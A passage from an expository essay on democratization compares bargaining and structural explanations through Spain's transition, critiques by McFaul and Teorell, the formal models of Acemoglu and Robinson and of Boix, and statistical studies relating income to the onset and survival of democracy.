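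Having the Moderates commit first can solve the problem. If they choose the Radicals, the Reformers go back to the Hardliners and the Moderates get 1. If they choose the Reformers, the Reformers join them and the Moderates get 3. So they choose the Reformers, and democracy with guarantees follows. Hermansson analyzes a game with the same rankings and finds that both sides gain if the opposition moves first. He doubts that the two sides could agree on this order in practice. They may not need to agree on it if the opposition can show restraint in public before the rulers give anything up.

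The Moderates may also rank democracy with guarantees first because they fear that a democracy without guarantees would provoke a coup. Siding with the Reformers is then better for them whatever the Reformers do, and the order of moves no longer matters. Hermansson built two-player games on Przeworski's ideas and likewise found that simultaneous choices lead to compromise only when both players rank compromise first. He concluded that democracy needs convinced democrats, but his mathematics shows only that both players must rank it first. A politician who expects to win elections can do that without any conviction.

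Elections can also happen without guarantees for the old rulers. Hermansson's own explanation of 1989 is that both sides changed their minds about who would win an open fight. The opposition backed down as long as everyone expected the regime to crush a revolt, but once everyone expected the regime to fall, the rulers backed down and got little in return.

The first version of the game also raises the question of whether a liberalized dictatorship can last. Przeworski thought it could not, because independent organizations would multiply until the rulers had to repress them or give way. He was right about many cases. *Democracy and the Market* (Przeworski, 1991) gives Czechoslovakia in 1968, Brazil in 1974 and Poland in 1981 as examples of openings that were reversed, though it also allows that a transition can get stuck partway. Later data suggest that getting stuck is fairly common. The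 appendix to *The Institutional Order of Liberalization* lists eight liberalizations in Albania and Algeria between 1919 and 2002, none of which it codes as a democratic transition. Five reverted, but two, both in Algeria, settled into stable regimes that held elections without becoming democratic, so the outcome in the game's top right-hand cell lasted.

### Spain, 1975 to 1978

Spain is the standard example of a negotiated transition, and it fits the second version of the game well. General Francisco Franco, who had ruled since the civil war of the 1930s, died in November 1975. The following July, King Juan Carlos appointed Adolfo Suárez as prime minister. Suárez had run the National Movement, the dictatorship's only legal political organization, so he was a Reformer in Przeworski's sense. He was also young and good on television, and could expect to compete for votes.

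He began with the Hardliners. In November 1976 he asked Franco's appointed parliament to approve a law that would replace it with an elected one, and the deputies approved it by 425 votes to 59. They were giving up their seats, but the change followed the dictatorship's own legal procedures, and nobody proposed to put them on trial. About 94% of those who voted in a referendum that December approved the law.

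The hardest issue was whether to legalize the Communist Party. Many army officers had fought the Communists in the civil war or grown up hearing about it, and the left would not have accepted an election without them as fully free. In January 1977, right-wing gunmen murdered labor lawyers linked to the party at an office in Madrid. The Communists responded with a large, orderly funeral procession instead of reprisals. Their leader, Santiago Carrillo, met Suárez in secret the next month. Suárez legalized the party in April, and within days it accepted the monarchy and the national flag, both of which the Republic it had fought for had rejected. The opposition had shown that it could restrain its own side before the Reformers took their largest risk by legalizing the party, much as the game requires.

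Suárez's new party, the Union of the Democratic Center, won the election of June 1977 with about a third of the vote. It had no majority in parliament, and prices were rising by roughly 25% a year. Suárez invited the party leaders to the Moncloa Palace, his official residence, and in October they signed two agreements, one economic and one political, known as the Moncloa Pacts. That same month, parliament passed an amnesty that freed political prisoners and also protected officials of the dictatorship from prosecution.

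| Side | What it conceded | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Suárez and the Reformers | Free elections and legal opposition parties; at the Moncloa, tax reform, more social spending and wider civil liberties | A monarchy and an army that stayed in place; wage restraint; time to govern without a majority |
| Socialists and Communists | Their demands for a provisional government and a clean break with the old state; at the Moncloa, pay rises tied to expected inflation instead of the higher past rate | Legal status, the release of prisoners, and a part in writing the constitution |
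| Franco's old officials | Their monopoly of office | Legal continuity and protection from prosecution |

Spain's agreements had all three features of a pact. The parties left private property and the army's command alone, and they divided the economic burden. They also settled wages without the union confederations' signatures, although the Communists had close ties to the largest one. Manuel Fraga, a former Franco minister who led the main party to Suárez's right, signed the economic agreement but not the political one. Inflation fell to about 16% by the end of 1978, and voters approved a democratic constitution that December. In February 1981 a group of officers seized parliament and held the deputies overnight, but the king opposed them and the coup collapsed. These officers closely fit O'Donnell and Schmitter's description of hard-liners who keep plotting after a transition.

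The Moncloa Pacts cannot explain the onset of Spanish democracy, because the leaders signed them four months after the first free election. They help explain the terms of the transition, and perhaps its survival. The earlier steps look more like a controlled handover. O'Donnell and Schmitter themselves say that leading members of the regime decided to liberalize while the opposition was weak and disorganized. They add that business supported the change partly because it expected democracy to open the way into the European Community, and that the timing of the change depended on Franco's death. A structuralist could accept all of this and still argue that Spain was so industrialized by 1975 that it would have become a democracy under some other politician. The bargaining account is strongest at explaining what this argument leaves out, such as why the monarchy survived and why nobody went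 to prison.

### Bargains and victories

McFaul, who also focuses on actors, raised the most damaging empirical objection. "Inert, invisible structures do not make democracies or dictatorships", he wrote. "People do." He argues that the theory of pacts has the balance of power backwards. By 2002, twenty-eight states in Europe and the former Soviet Union had abandoned communism, but he counted only eight as liberal democracies. According to the theory, those eight should have been places where the two sides were evenly matched and had to compromise.

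McFaul found something close to the reverse. Democracy came fastest and was most stable where democrats were much stronger than the old regime and could write the rules themselves. Where the old rulers were much stronger, they set up a new dictatorship. An even balance tended to produce long confrontations, followed by unstable regimes that were partly democratic at best. In most of these transitions the stronger side imposed the new regime, so its beliefs mattered a great deal. Writers on pacts, by contrast, had emphasized that a country could reach democracy without democrats.

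Defenders of the bargaining view can reasonably reply that it was meant for a limited set of cases. O'Donnell and Schmitter wrote about "certain authoritarian regimes", most of them military or right-wing governments in capitalist countries, and said that they had no theory to test. A pact works partly by excluding the largest issues from negotiation. In Spain or Brazil, negotiators could leave property alone. In the former Soviet bloc, property, and in several countries the borders of the state, were open to dispute at the same time as the political system. McFaul reports Wood's point that parties find it harder to agree when the stakes are indivisible and the results irreversible. On this view, one would therefore expect fewer successful pacts after communism. McFaul also notes that writers on pacts treated them as helpful but never as necessary.

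Poland and Hungary also complicate his picture. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, whom Hermansson quotes, coined "refolution" for their mixture of reform from above and pressure from below, which ruling and opposition elites mediated through negotiation. In early 1989, the Polish government and the Solidarity movement held formal talks and agreed to reserve most seats in the lower house for the Communists and their allies. Solidarity then won nearly every seat it could contest and led the government within months. One can call this a pact that opened the way to democracy or a victory that made the pact irrelevant, depending on whether one is explaining the election or the regime that followed.

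The reply about scope saves the theory of pacts by limiting it to fewer transitions. McFaul says that even in the earlier transitions in southern Europe and Latin America, soft-liners in the regime most often set the terms, although theorists gave most of their attention to pacts. Przeworski's style of reasoning holds up better because it never required an even balance of power. Hermansson's version already covers the case in which everyone expects the regime to lose a fight. But then the distribution of power explains most of the outcome, and McFaul's own theory has the same problem. He adds two factors, territorial disputes and closeness to the West, to account for the countries that do not fit it. The first resembles Rustow's condition of national unity, and the second was not something politicians chose.

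### When consent explains consent

Teorell objects to the form of the explanation. In *Explaining democratization*, he credits the bargaining school with bringing decisions back into the study of democratization. But he argues that it looks at a few people over a short period, and seldom asks why those people were there or what shaped their preferences. As a result, its causes are very close to what they are meant to explain. Saying that a country became democratic because its rulers agreed to democracy is nearly circular.

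Teorell's example is a study by Gretchen Casper and Michelle Taylor, who compared twenty-four attempted transitions between 1973 and 1990. He considers their research design unusually sophisticated for work of this kind. One of their main findings was that a transition is more likely to succeed when the rulers acquiesce in the public's demands for democracy. This is almost certainly true, but it doesn't explain why some rulers acquiesce and others don't. Teorell concludes that better data would not help, because the theory itself is flawed.

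Teorell's criticism applies more to some bargaining explanations than to others. Collier distinguishes two ways of thinking about choice in this literature, and complains that writers neither developed them fully nor resolved the tension between them. One stresses leadership, skill and chance. The other describes a strategic situation and works out what a sensible person would do in it. Teorell's criticism is fair if the explanation is that Spain became democratic because Suárez was skillful, and the evidence of his skill is that Spain became democratic. It can also be made of O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim that no opposition can force out a united regime with the capacity and will to repress, since observers often discover how united a regime was only after it has fallen.

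Przeworski's game is easier to defend because it can be tested in a way that Casper and Taylor's finding cannot. It predicts that Reformers will choose democracy if they expect to do well in elections and can trust the Moderates. Both conditions can hold or fail before anyone has agreed to anything, so the game does not explain the Reformers' choice by their consent. A regime whose Reformers met both conditions but still refused to leave the Hardliners would count against the theory.

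The defense still does not explain where the payoffs come from. Looking back in his SSRC essay, Przeworski suggested that long-term processes must alter the strategic situation until a compromise becomes possible. He had described the choice well but had not explained what changes the payoffs. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, among others, have tried to explain this, deriving the payoffs from inequality and the threat of revolt. Haggard and Kaufman similarly want research on the political mechanisms that link conditions such as inequality to the emergence of democracy.

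The payoffs are hard to measure in advance because rulers act on what they expect. Poland's Communists agreed to the 1989 election and then did far worse than they had expected, so a prediction based on their real prospects would have been wrong. Historians have to recover such expectations from minutes and memoirs. For Spain, they would need to show that Suárez and his colleagues expected to win votes before they gave up the dictatorship's powers. In 1976 those men could base their expectations on opinion surveys and on the last free election, held forty years earlier.

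## How the two explanations have been combined

Many political scientists think the dispute rests on a false choice. In their view the structural and bargaining explanations are complementary, and an account of Spain needs both its industrial economy and Suárez's negotiations. People who say this can mean three different things:

- Conditions explain whether a democracy survives, and bargaining explains how it begins.
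- Conditions determine which options the actors have and what each option is worth to them, and bargaining selects among the outcomes left open.
- Different countries reach democracy by different paths.

These claims can conflict. If conditions set the negotiators' payoffs, they also help to explain onset, but the claim about survival attributes onset to bargaining.

### Bargaining for onset, conditions for survival

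Rustow's two questions suggest that structural research explains which democracies last, while research on bargaining explains how democracies start. This would account for the good evidence on both sides, since Lipset compared democracies that had already lasted and O'Donnell and Schmitter studied dictatorships as they broke down.

McFaul instead uses the two explanations for different time spans. He accepts structural accounts for the long run but considers them unsuitable for explaining differences over a short period. The two approaches have different implications for a rich dictatorship. If structural conditions affect only whether a democracy survives, the country's wealth has no bearing on whether it will become one. In McFaul's view, wealth may indicate that the country will eventually become a democracy, but not when.

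A strict division also cannot easily account for bargains with lasting effects. In *Getting to Democracy*, a talk at a workshop for the United States government's aid agency, Karl (1991) sorted transitions by whether elites or mass movements drove them, and by whether force or compromise settled them. She expected an imposed transition to produce a conservative democracy, in which the dominant group keeps so many privileges that later governments can change little. Pacts would tend to produce "corporatist" democracies, where organized interests such as unions and employers share in making policy. Heavy mass involvement would lead to more competitive democracies. She also suggested that democracies were least likely to survive when no clear mode of transition had prevailed. These hypotheses were drawn largely from Latin America, but if they are right, bargaining also helps to explain whether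 democracies survive.

Structural conditions may also help to explain the onset of transitions. Karl argued against the wealth theory by pointing out that many countries had become democracies while their incomes were falling. But a depression is also a structural condition, since no single actor controls it. Her evidence weighs against Lipset's version of the structural explanation, which concerns levels of wealth, and is compatible with a version in which economic crises determine the timing.

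### Bargains within limits

Karl rejected both the search for necessary preconditions and the opposite assumption that "all is choice" during a transition. In a 1990 article, she called her own approach "structured contingency". The parties bargain with very unequal resources and within institutions left by the old regime, so some bargains are impossible from the start.

The limits differ by region. Karl thought the overriding problem in Latin America was whether the armed forces would tolerate a democracy that curbed their privileges. In Eastern Europe it was whether Communist officials would give up their hold on administrative posts and let productive property pass to private citizens. Spain had an easier problem than most of Latin America, because Franco had already put the military under civilian control. Suárez had to worry about hostile officers, but the army as an institution was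 not used to governing.

Members of Karl's audience asked whether her theory had preconditions of its own, since a pact seemed to need organizations strong enough to discipline their followers and at least one rival strong enough to force a stalemate. Karl answered that Venezuela had neither when its parties made their pact. The party leaders built up their followings while they negotiated, and a powerful group voluntarily gave its competitors control of some unions and ministries. This is a good example of choice, because the group could have kept more, but it is in tension with her statement in the same talk that stalemate is the key to building democracy.

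In *Rethinking Agency and Structure in the Study of Regime Change* (1999), James Mahoney and Richard Snyder compared three ways of combining the two explanations, which they called the funnel, path-dependent and eclectic strategies. A researcher using the funnel strategy begins with the broadest conditions, such as the world economy, and works down through classes and institutions to individual leaders, using each level to explain what the broader ones have left unexplained. The path-dependent strategy puts the two explanations in sequence. Leaders make choices at a critical juncture, a short period when more outcomes than usual are possible, and the results constrain everyone who comes later. The eclectic strategy starts from one approach and borrows parts of the other, for example by studying leaders' decisions while tracing their interests to social conditions.

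The choice of strategy can determine the answer in advance. The funnel favors structure because it considers broad conditions first and attributes to them anything that conditions and leaders could both explain. The path-dependent strategy appears to favor choice, at least at the juncture, but *Study of Critical Junctures* notes that historical work on long periods often traces a divergence to earlier conditions rather than to what people did during the juncture. In Moore's book, for example, English and Prussian landlords had been farming in different ways for generations before their countries took different political routes, so the juncture only made an older difference visible.

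### Why a threatened elite extends the vote

Economists have the most detailed accounts of how structural conditions might affect bargaining. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) modeled a dictatorship of the rich over a poor majority to explain why an elite that fears revolution would give up power when it could give away money instead.

The poor gain from taxing the rich, so the rich, while they rule, set taxes as low as they safely can. The poor cannot vote but can revolt, and in the model a revolt succeeds whenever enough people join it. People join if they expect to gain more than they lose. They lose less during a recession, because there is less output to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), add that the threat of revolt also comes and goes for other reasons. Large groups find it hard to organize, and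 wars or political crises sometimes make it easier for a while.

A threatened elite can offer to tax itself more and share out the proceeds. But when the recession ends, the threat fades and the elite has no reason to keep paying. The poor can foresee this, so they have little reason to trust a promise of later redistribution. Extending the vote deals with this commitment problem by giving the people who want redistribution control over future taxes. J. R. Stephens, a campaigner in the British Chartist movement for universal male suffrage, described the vote as a way to secure a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner.

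The condition under which revolution pays can be written for one poor person. Let *y* be that person's income in a normal period without redistribution, *t* the income under the tax rate that the poor would choose, and *r* the income after a revolution. A recession cuts all of these to a fraction *a*. A revolution destroys output while it is going on, so that only a fraction *μ* remains in that period. Recessions occur with probability *s*, and *β*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much people value the next period compared with the present one. In a recession, revolution pays if:

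*aμr* + *K*(1 − *s* + *sa*)*r* > *at* + *K*[(1 − *s*)*y* + *sat*], where *K* = *β*/(1 − *β*)

The left side is the value of revolution, first for the present period and then for all later ones. The right side is the most the elite can offer while keeping power. It includes full redistribution now and in every later recession, but none in normal periods, because the elite would have no reason to pay then. *K* is the weight people give to the whole future.

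Suppose, using invented numbers, that a poor person earns 40 in a normal period, would have 60 with full redistribution, and would have 55 after a revolution. A recession occurs in one period out of ten and halves all incomes. A revolution leaves only a fifth of output in the period when it happens. With *β* at two-thirds, *K* is 2, so people give the future as a whole twice the weight of the present.

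| What happens in a recession | This period | All later periods | Total value to a poor person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poor revolt | 5.5 | 104.5 | 110 |
| The elite redistributes but keeps power | 30 | 78 | 108 |
| The elite extends the vote | 30 | 114 | 144 |

In a recession, revolution is worth slightly more to the poor than the best concession, so concessions will not prevent it. The vote is worth 144, more than either, and the rich extend it because they would lose everything in a revolution. If the rich could bind themselves to redistribute forever, that promise would also be worth 144 and they could keep their power. In a normal period the poor do not threaten revolution, because it would bring them 115.5, while life under the rich, with concessions in recessions, would bring them 118.

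In the model, frequent recessions also make the elite's promises more believable, because the elite makes concessions in every recession. If recessions come in three periods out of ten, a revolution during a recession is worth 99 and concessions are worth 104, so the elite can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson derive the same result in general form. In the book, they also conclude that a working class able to threaten the elite permanently might get redistribution without democracy.

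That conclusion distinguishes the model from the class version of the structural explanation. Rueschemeyer and colleagues expected democracy to become more likely as workers grew stronger. In the model, people have a reason to demand the vote only if they expect to lose their strength, because they want an institution that will preserve their advantage.

### From the first vote to the next coup

The vote would be a weak commitment if the elite could easily take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that institutions tend to last once people have invested in them. Parties and unions form to use the new opportunities, and their members would lose a lot if democracy fell. An elected government may also gain some control over the army.

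When these protections are weak, the commitment problem returns with the sides reversed. The rich can mount a coup during a recession, and the poor can offer lower taxes to prevent it, but they have no reason to keep taxes low after the danger has passed. If the rich would lose a great deal by mounting a coup, democracy is secure. If they would lose a moderate amount, democracy survives because the poor cut taxes in recessions. If they would lose little, the country alternates between regimes. Argentina opened its elections to all men in 1912, had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and returned to elected government after each.

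Inequality can help both to start a democracy and to destroy one. It gives the poor more reason to revolt, and it gives the rich more reason to overthrow a democracy, because poorer voters choose higher taxes. Inequality's role in both is compatible with Rustow's warning that the onset and survival of democracy may have different causes, but not with explaining onset by bargaining alone.

The book adds repression as an alternative to both concessions and extending the vote. Elites repress when they would lose more from democracy than from repression. Landowners are more likely to repress than industrialists, because land is easy to tax and a landowner loses less from turmoil than a factory owner who depends on cooperation at work. Some landowners also rely on forced or tied labor, which democracy would threaten. The book thus includes Moore's landlords in its account, and a researcher can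 estimate their payoffs from what they own.

Pacts also fit here, because a guarantee that limits what the majority can do reduces what the elite would lose under democracy and makes repression less tempting. In South Africa, the African National Congress accepted such limits to get a settlement with the white minority. Sweden adopted proportional representation for the same purpose.

This partly explains what changes the payoffs, which Przeworski's game left open. Acemoglu and Robinson complain that such games assign payoffs to the players without explaining them, and that they define a hard-liner as someone who prefers dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson instead derive that preference from how much wealth a person has and in what form. They conclude that "there is no dichotomy at all between structural and strategic approaches".

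The combination gives structure more weight than bargaining. Everyone in the basic model acts strategically, but a given combination of inequality, recessions and costs of revolt leads to one outcome, which a more skillful negotiator could not change. How far the poor can believe the elite's promises also depends on conditions, such as how often recessions come. Differences between countries therefore come from their conditions. Bargaining still explains why a threat leads to votes instead of a temporary increase in welfare, but it does not determine which outcome a country gets. Acemoglu and Robinson also discuss an extension in which people make investments that pay off under only one kind of regime. That version can have more than one stable outcome, and conditions alone then do not determine which one a country gets.

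Another difficulty is that the model assumes people know everyone's preferences, the cost of repression and how much a revolution would destroy, as Teorell points out in *Explaining democratization*. Poland's Communists in 1989 did not even know how many seats they would win. The model also assumes that people care only about income, which leaves out anyone who wants the vote for the sake of equal standing or protection from the police.

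The historical support consists mostly of examples. In 1831 the British prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that his limited reform of the franchise was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He was trying to win over people who disliked reform, so he had good reason to stress the danger. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite Sweden, where demonstrations and a strike accompanied the reforms. The 1902 strike is consistent with democratization under threat, but it fits their model less well. The model requires a threat that the poor expect to fade, whereas leading Conservatives expected the pressure for suffrage to continue and eventually succeed.

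### Two predictions about inequality

The political scientist Carles Boix proposed a simpler model in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), which *Explaining democratization* describes clearly. The rich choose whether to repress, and the poor choose whether to revolt. People again care about their incomes, and a poor majority would use democracy to tax the rich. If incomes are more equal at the start, there is less to redistribute, so the rich have less to fear.

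Boix's other main condition is how easily wealth can leave the country. Governments have to keep taxes low if owners can move their capital abroad and earn nearly as much there. These owners therefore have less reason to fear democracy than people whose income depends on local land or mines.

In both models, a very unequal country is unlikely to become a democracy because its elite will repress opposition. Their predictions differ for equal countries, as Haggard and Kaufman note in their review of the research.

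| Level of inequality in a dictatorship | Boix | Acemoglu and Robinson |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Democracy is most likely, since the rich would lose little | Democracy is less likely, since the poor have little reason to revolt |
| Intermediate | Democracy is less likely than at low inequality | Democracy is most likely, since the poor pose a threat and repression is not worth its cost |
| High | Democracy is unlikely, since the rich repress | Democracy is unlikely, since the rich repress |

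The numerical example shows why equality can hold back democracy. If a poor person's normal income rises from 40 to 44 and everything else stays the same, the elite's concessions become worth 115.2. Revolution is still worth 110, so the elite no longer needs to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use Singapore as an example of a dictatorship whose citizens are comfortable enough to leave it in place. Boix's model has more difficulty explaining such a country, since the rich there should have little to fear from elections.

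Acemoglu and Robinson describe Boix's model as a simple static version of their own earlier work. Because a static model has no later period in which anyone could break a promise, it cannot explain why the poor would ask for votes when they could ask for money. It does explain why the rich might fear letting the poor vote. Boix's theory is closer to a structural explanation with two decision-makers added than to a theory of negotiation. Statistical tests of the predictions about inequality have given mixed results.

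### Several paths

Some scholars doubt that one mechanism could explain every transition. In *Paths Toward Democracy* (1999), Ruth Berins Collier compared countries in western Europe and South America, considering both elite strategy and working-class protest. She found that workers did less to win the early extensions of the vote than scholars in the class tradition supposed, but more in the transitions of the 1970s and 1980s than O'Donnell and Schmitter had allowed. The balance between protest and elite strategy varied from case to case, and neither literature described it correctly for all of them.

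Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867, which gave the vote to many urban workers, shows how hard it can be to assign a country to a path. In one interpretation, which Collier takes up, Benjamin Disraeli and William Gladstone were competing for supporters, and each hoped the new voters would favor his party. Acemoglu and Robinson find this unconvincing and point to fear of violence. They consider elite reforms without outside pressure too rare to support any generalization. They also argue that challenges from excluded citizens usually cause the elite splits that O'Donnell and Schmitter described.

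Haggard and Kaufman give a reason not to apply one mechanism so broadly. In the case histories they compiled, mass mobilization was an important factor in somewhat more than half of the transitions between 1980 and 2008, which is too many for a theory that concentrates on negotiations among leaders. But mass pressure seems to have mattered much less in the remaining large minority, and the threat of revolution is unlikely to explain those transitions.

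They conclude that the search for one overarching theory of democratization, or a "taproot", is probably misguided. Even the generalizations that do well in statistical tests have many exceptions. They recommend looking for combinations of causes and for equifinality, which means that different causes can lead to the same result. Doh Chull Shin went further in a 1994 review of the field, proposing that the causes of democracy vary from country to country and from one wave of transitions to the next. Acemoglu and Robinson replied that Shin's "general propositions" seemed to be "that there are no general propositions". They argued that every social event is complicated and that a theory has to leave things out.

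Their reply works better against Shin than against Haggard and Kaufman, who use the cases that the general theories get wrong as evidence that several paths exist. Still, a researcher can always explain an exception by giving it a separate path. A theory of several paths is informative only if it has few paths and indicates beforehand which countries will take each one. Karl's modes of transition do not quite do this. She classified Poland as starting under reform, moving toward a pact in 1981 with the rise of Solidarity, then to imposition when the military regime rejected the new rules, back to a pact in 1989, and to reform again after the election. This sequence describes Polish history well enough, but nobody could have used her modes in 1980 to predict it.

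### When "both matter" could be false

If saying that structure and bargaining "both matter" means only that people make decisions in circumstances they did not choose, it is true of every political event and nobody in the dispute denies it. It also does not resolve the dispute, because it implies no view about what would have happened if the conditions or the negotiators had been different.

The claim that conditions explain the survival of democracy and bargaining explains its onset can be tested. It would be false if conditions predicted the fall of dictatorships as well as they predict the survival of democracies. It would also be false if, among countries with similar conditions, the terms of the transition made a large difference to how long democracy lasted.

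The claim that negotiators choose among bargains within limits set by structural conditions needs two kinds of evidence. First, it must show that some bargains are unattainable under certain conditions even when capable people want them. Otherwise, the bargaining explanation is enough. Second, it must show that countries in similar conditions sometimes get different results because their negotiators chose differently. If they don't, negotiation is just the means by which conditions take effect, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model.

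Researchers also have to state the limits before they know the outcome. Otherwise, if Venezuela's pact had failed, an observer could have blamed its weak opposition and called the failure structural. O'Donnell and Schmitter made a claim that was easier to disprove when they wrote that every known transition to democracy had left the capitalist class's property rights intact. Portugal is a difficult case for that claim because its revolutionary governments nationalized the banks and much of heavy industry in 1975, and the country still became a stable democracy.

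It may be impossible to say what share of a transition was due to each cause. In the numerical example, the elite extends the vote only because there is a recession and its promises are not credible. If either were missing, the elite would keep power, so neither accounts for half of the result or any other fraction. Comparing the two causes makes more sense across countries, where one can ask whether transitions vary more with conditions or with the way people bargained.

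For Sweden, the claim might be that by 1907 industry and the labor movement had made it impossible to keep refusing manhood suffrage, but had left the electoral system open to negotiation. Prussia is a difficult case for the first half of this claim. It was more industrial than Sweden and had a very large socialist movement, yet its rulers refused equal suffrage until the defeat of 1918. A structuralist could point to the Junkers, whose power had no close equivalent in Sweden. That would be a definite claim about which condition set the limit, and one could test it on other industrial countries with powerful landlords.

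## Do social conditions decide when transitions begin, or only whether they last?

Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied whether wealth and class structure bring democracy about or only help it last, partly by listing every dictatorship and democracy year by year and counting how often each kind falls at each level of income. They still disagree because the answer depends on the period they study and on whether they compare countries with each other or each country with its own past.

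### How often regimes fall

Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, pointed out that two different processes could produce Lipset's correlation. In one, dictatorships turn into democracies as they get richer. In the other, dictatorships fall at any level of income, for reasons such as a lost war or the death of a founder, but the democracies that replace them last only in rich countries. The second process would also eventually make rich countries democratic, since every democracy that appeared in one would last.

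To tell the two apart, Przeworski and Limongi classified the governments of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships. They left out six countries that earned at least half their income from oil. The table gives the proportion of regimes that changed in an average year. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The figures in brackets are the number of country-years (one country observed for one year).

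| Income per head | Dictatorships that became democracies | Democracies that became dictatorships |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% (6 of 915) | 12.5% (9 of 72) |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% (18 of 727) | 5.7% (14 of 245) |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% (8 of 290) | 3.8% (7 of 184) |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% (3 of 186) | 3.3% (5 of 150) |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% (6 of 122) | 1.9% (2 of 107) |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% (5 of 78) | 0.9% (1 of 113) |
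| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% (2 of 32) | 0.8% (1 of 121) |
| Over $7,000 | 3.3% (1 of 30) | 0% (0 of 619) |

Democracies were less likely to fall at each higher level of income. A democracy with an income below $1,000 could expect to last about eight years. No democracy fell above $6,055, which was Argentina's income in 1975, the year before its coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, and 252 of those were years of economic crisis. Poorer democracies were much more sensitive to economic downturns. Across all incomes, democracies fell at a rate of 5.2% a year after incomes had declined and 1.6% after they had grown. Dictatorships also gave way to democracy more often after a decline (2.6%) than after growth (1.8%). Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts a difference in that direction, but this one is small.

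Przeworski and Limongi concluded that there were "no grounds to believe that economic development breeds democracies". They found no income at which a dictatorship became likely to fall. They estimated that a country with an income of $4,115 a head was as likely to be a democracy as a dictatorship, yet the dictatorships in Singapore, East Germany and Taiwan survived for many years after passing that level. Only nineteen dictatorships had grown over a long period and reached that income, and those that fell did so at widely varying incomes. A transition that seems to follow from growth may also be a coincidence. If Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2% chance each year of falling for reasons unrelated to growth, it would have had about a 50% chance of falling between 1961 and 1995.

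Przeworski and Limongi's conclusion is stronger than their table supports. The rate at which dictatorships became democracies rose almost tenfold, though unevenly, between the poorest group and the $5,001–6,000 group. They replied that this rise hardly affects how many rich countries end up as democracies. If *p* is the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and *q* is the chance of the reverse, the long-run share of democracies is *p*/(*p* + *q*). Above $5,000, *p* was 5.7% and *q* was 0.23%, which gives a share of 96%. If *p* had been only 2.1%, the average for all dictatorships, the share would still have been 90%.

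A higher rate of transition changes the long-run share only a little, but it makes a group of rich countries approach that share much faster. By the same arithmetic, the group would move halfway there in about eleven years at the higher rate and about thirty at the lower rate.

### Starting the count in 1850

Przeworski and Limongi repeated their argument in a 2000 book, *Democracy and Development*, with Michael Alvarez and José Antonio Cheibub. In *Endogenous Democratization*, Boix and Stokes (2003) reproduced the book's main statistical model and pointed out that it showed a small but significant effect of income on onset, which the book had played down. They also doubted that a theory could explain survival without explaining onset. Przeworski and Limongi had suggested that people in rich countries gain less from seizing everything, because extra income matters less to those who already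 have plenty. Boix and Stokes modeled this as two games, one starting under democracy and the other under dictatorship. Under the same assumptions, greater wealth made democracy more attractive in both.

They objected mainly to the starting date. Most rich countries had already become democracies by 1950, so a count starting then missed their transitions. Of the twenty countries that entered the data with incomes above $4,000, seventeen were already democracies. Too few rich dictatorships remained to support firm estimates. In the table's highest income group, one more transition would have doubled the rate.

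Boix and Stokes therefore extended the data back to 1850, which gave them 6,143 country-years. They counted a country in the earlier period as a democracy if it had free and competitive elections, a government answerable to voters or parliament, and the vote for at least half of all men. Before 1925, the yearly chance of a transition to democracy was below 5% at an income of $1,000 and above 20% at $3,500. After 1945, the effect of income in the same model was so small that it could have been chance. But income protected existing democracies much less before 1925 than after 1945.

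Boix and Stokes argued that the postwar effect was weak because the Soviet Union had prevented democracy in eastern Europe however rich the region became, and because oil income could make a country rich while its wealth stayed in the ground, where a democratic majority could tax it. When they excluded Soviet-dominated and oil-producing countries and controlled for religion, colonial history and other factors, they estimated that the yearly chance of a transition rose from 6% at $1,000 to 33% at $12,000. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the richest dictatorship in Przeworski and Limongi's sample was Singapore, at $11,698, and it did not fall. Soviet domination is also hard to classify, because reformers in Poland had to treat it as a fixed condition even though Mikhail Gorbachev was able to change it and did.

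Income itself is probably not the cause. Before 1950 a country had an even chance of being democratic at about $2,500 per person, and afterwards at about $4,000, which would be odd if income alone were the cause. When Boix and Stokes added schooling and the distribution of farmland to their model, the effect of income weakened. The yearly chance of a transition was under 1% where less than a quarter of the economy was urban and industrial, and about 10% where more than three-quarters was. This fits the class version of the structural explanation.

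Boix and Stokes put most weight on economic equality, but their evidence for this is less convincing. They had almost no data on incomes within countries before the Second World War, so they used literacy and the share of land in family farms instead. Geddes, in *What Causes Democratization?*, observes that a larger share of family farms lowered the chance of a transition, contrary to the theory. Haggard and Kaufman's review lists several other statistical studies that found no significant link between inequality and transitions.

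### Comparing a country with itself

All these studies compare rich countries with poor ones, and some older difference between the countries might explain both their incomes and their politics. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Income and Democracy*, illustrated this with the United States and Colombia. The United States is richer and more democratic, but it also had a different colonial history, early institutions and distribution of land. They argued that to learn whether income matters, one should test whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it gets richer.

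Fixed effects are the statistical way to ask this. The researcher gives each country its own baseline, which absorbs everything about the country that stayed the same throughout the period. Leaving out the error term and some optional controls, the model is:

*d* = *αd*₀ + *γy*₀ + *μ* + *δ*

Here *d* is a country's democracy score, from 0 to 1, *d*₀ is its score five years earlier, and *y*₀ is the logarithm of its income five years earlier. The term *δ* is the country's baseline, *γ* measures the effect of income, and *μ* captures changes that affect all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War.

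Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the model for 1960 to 2000, using political rights scores from the American organization Freedom House. Without the baselines, *γ* was 0.072, a modest effect. A country that doubled its income would gain about 0.05 points over the next five years and 0.17 in the long run, compared with a gap of 0.5 between the United States and Colombia. With the baselines, *γ* fell to 0.010, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Education also lost its effect.

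Fixed effects cannot remove influences that change over time, or the effect of democracy on income. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used a country's earlier savings rate and its trading partners' incomes, which should affect politics only through the country's own income. They again found that income had no positive effect on democracy, and they found the same in a sample covering the whole twentieth century.

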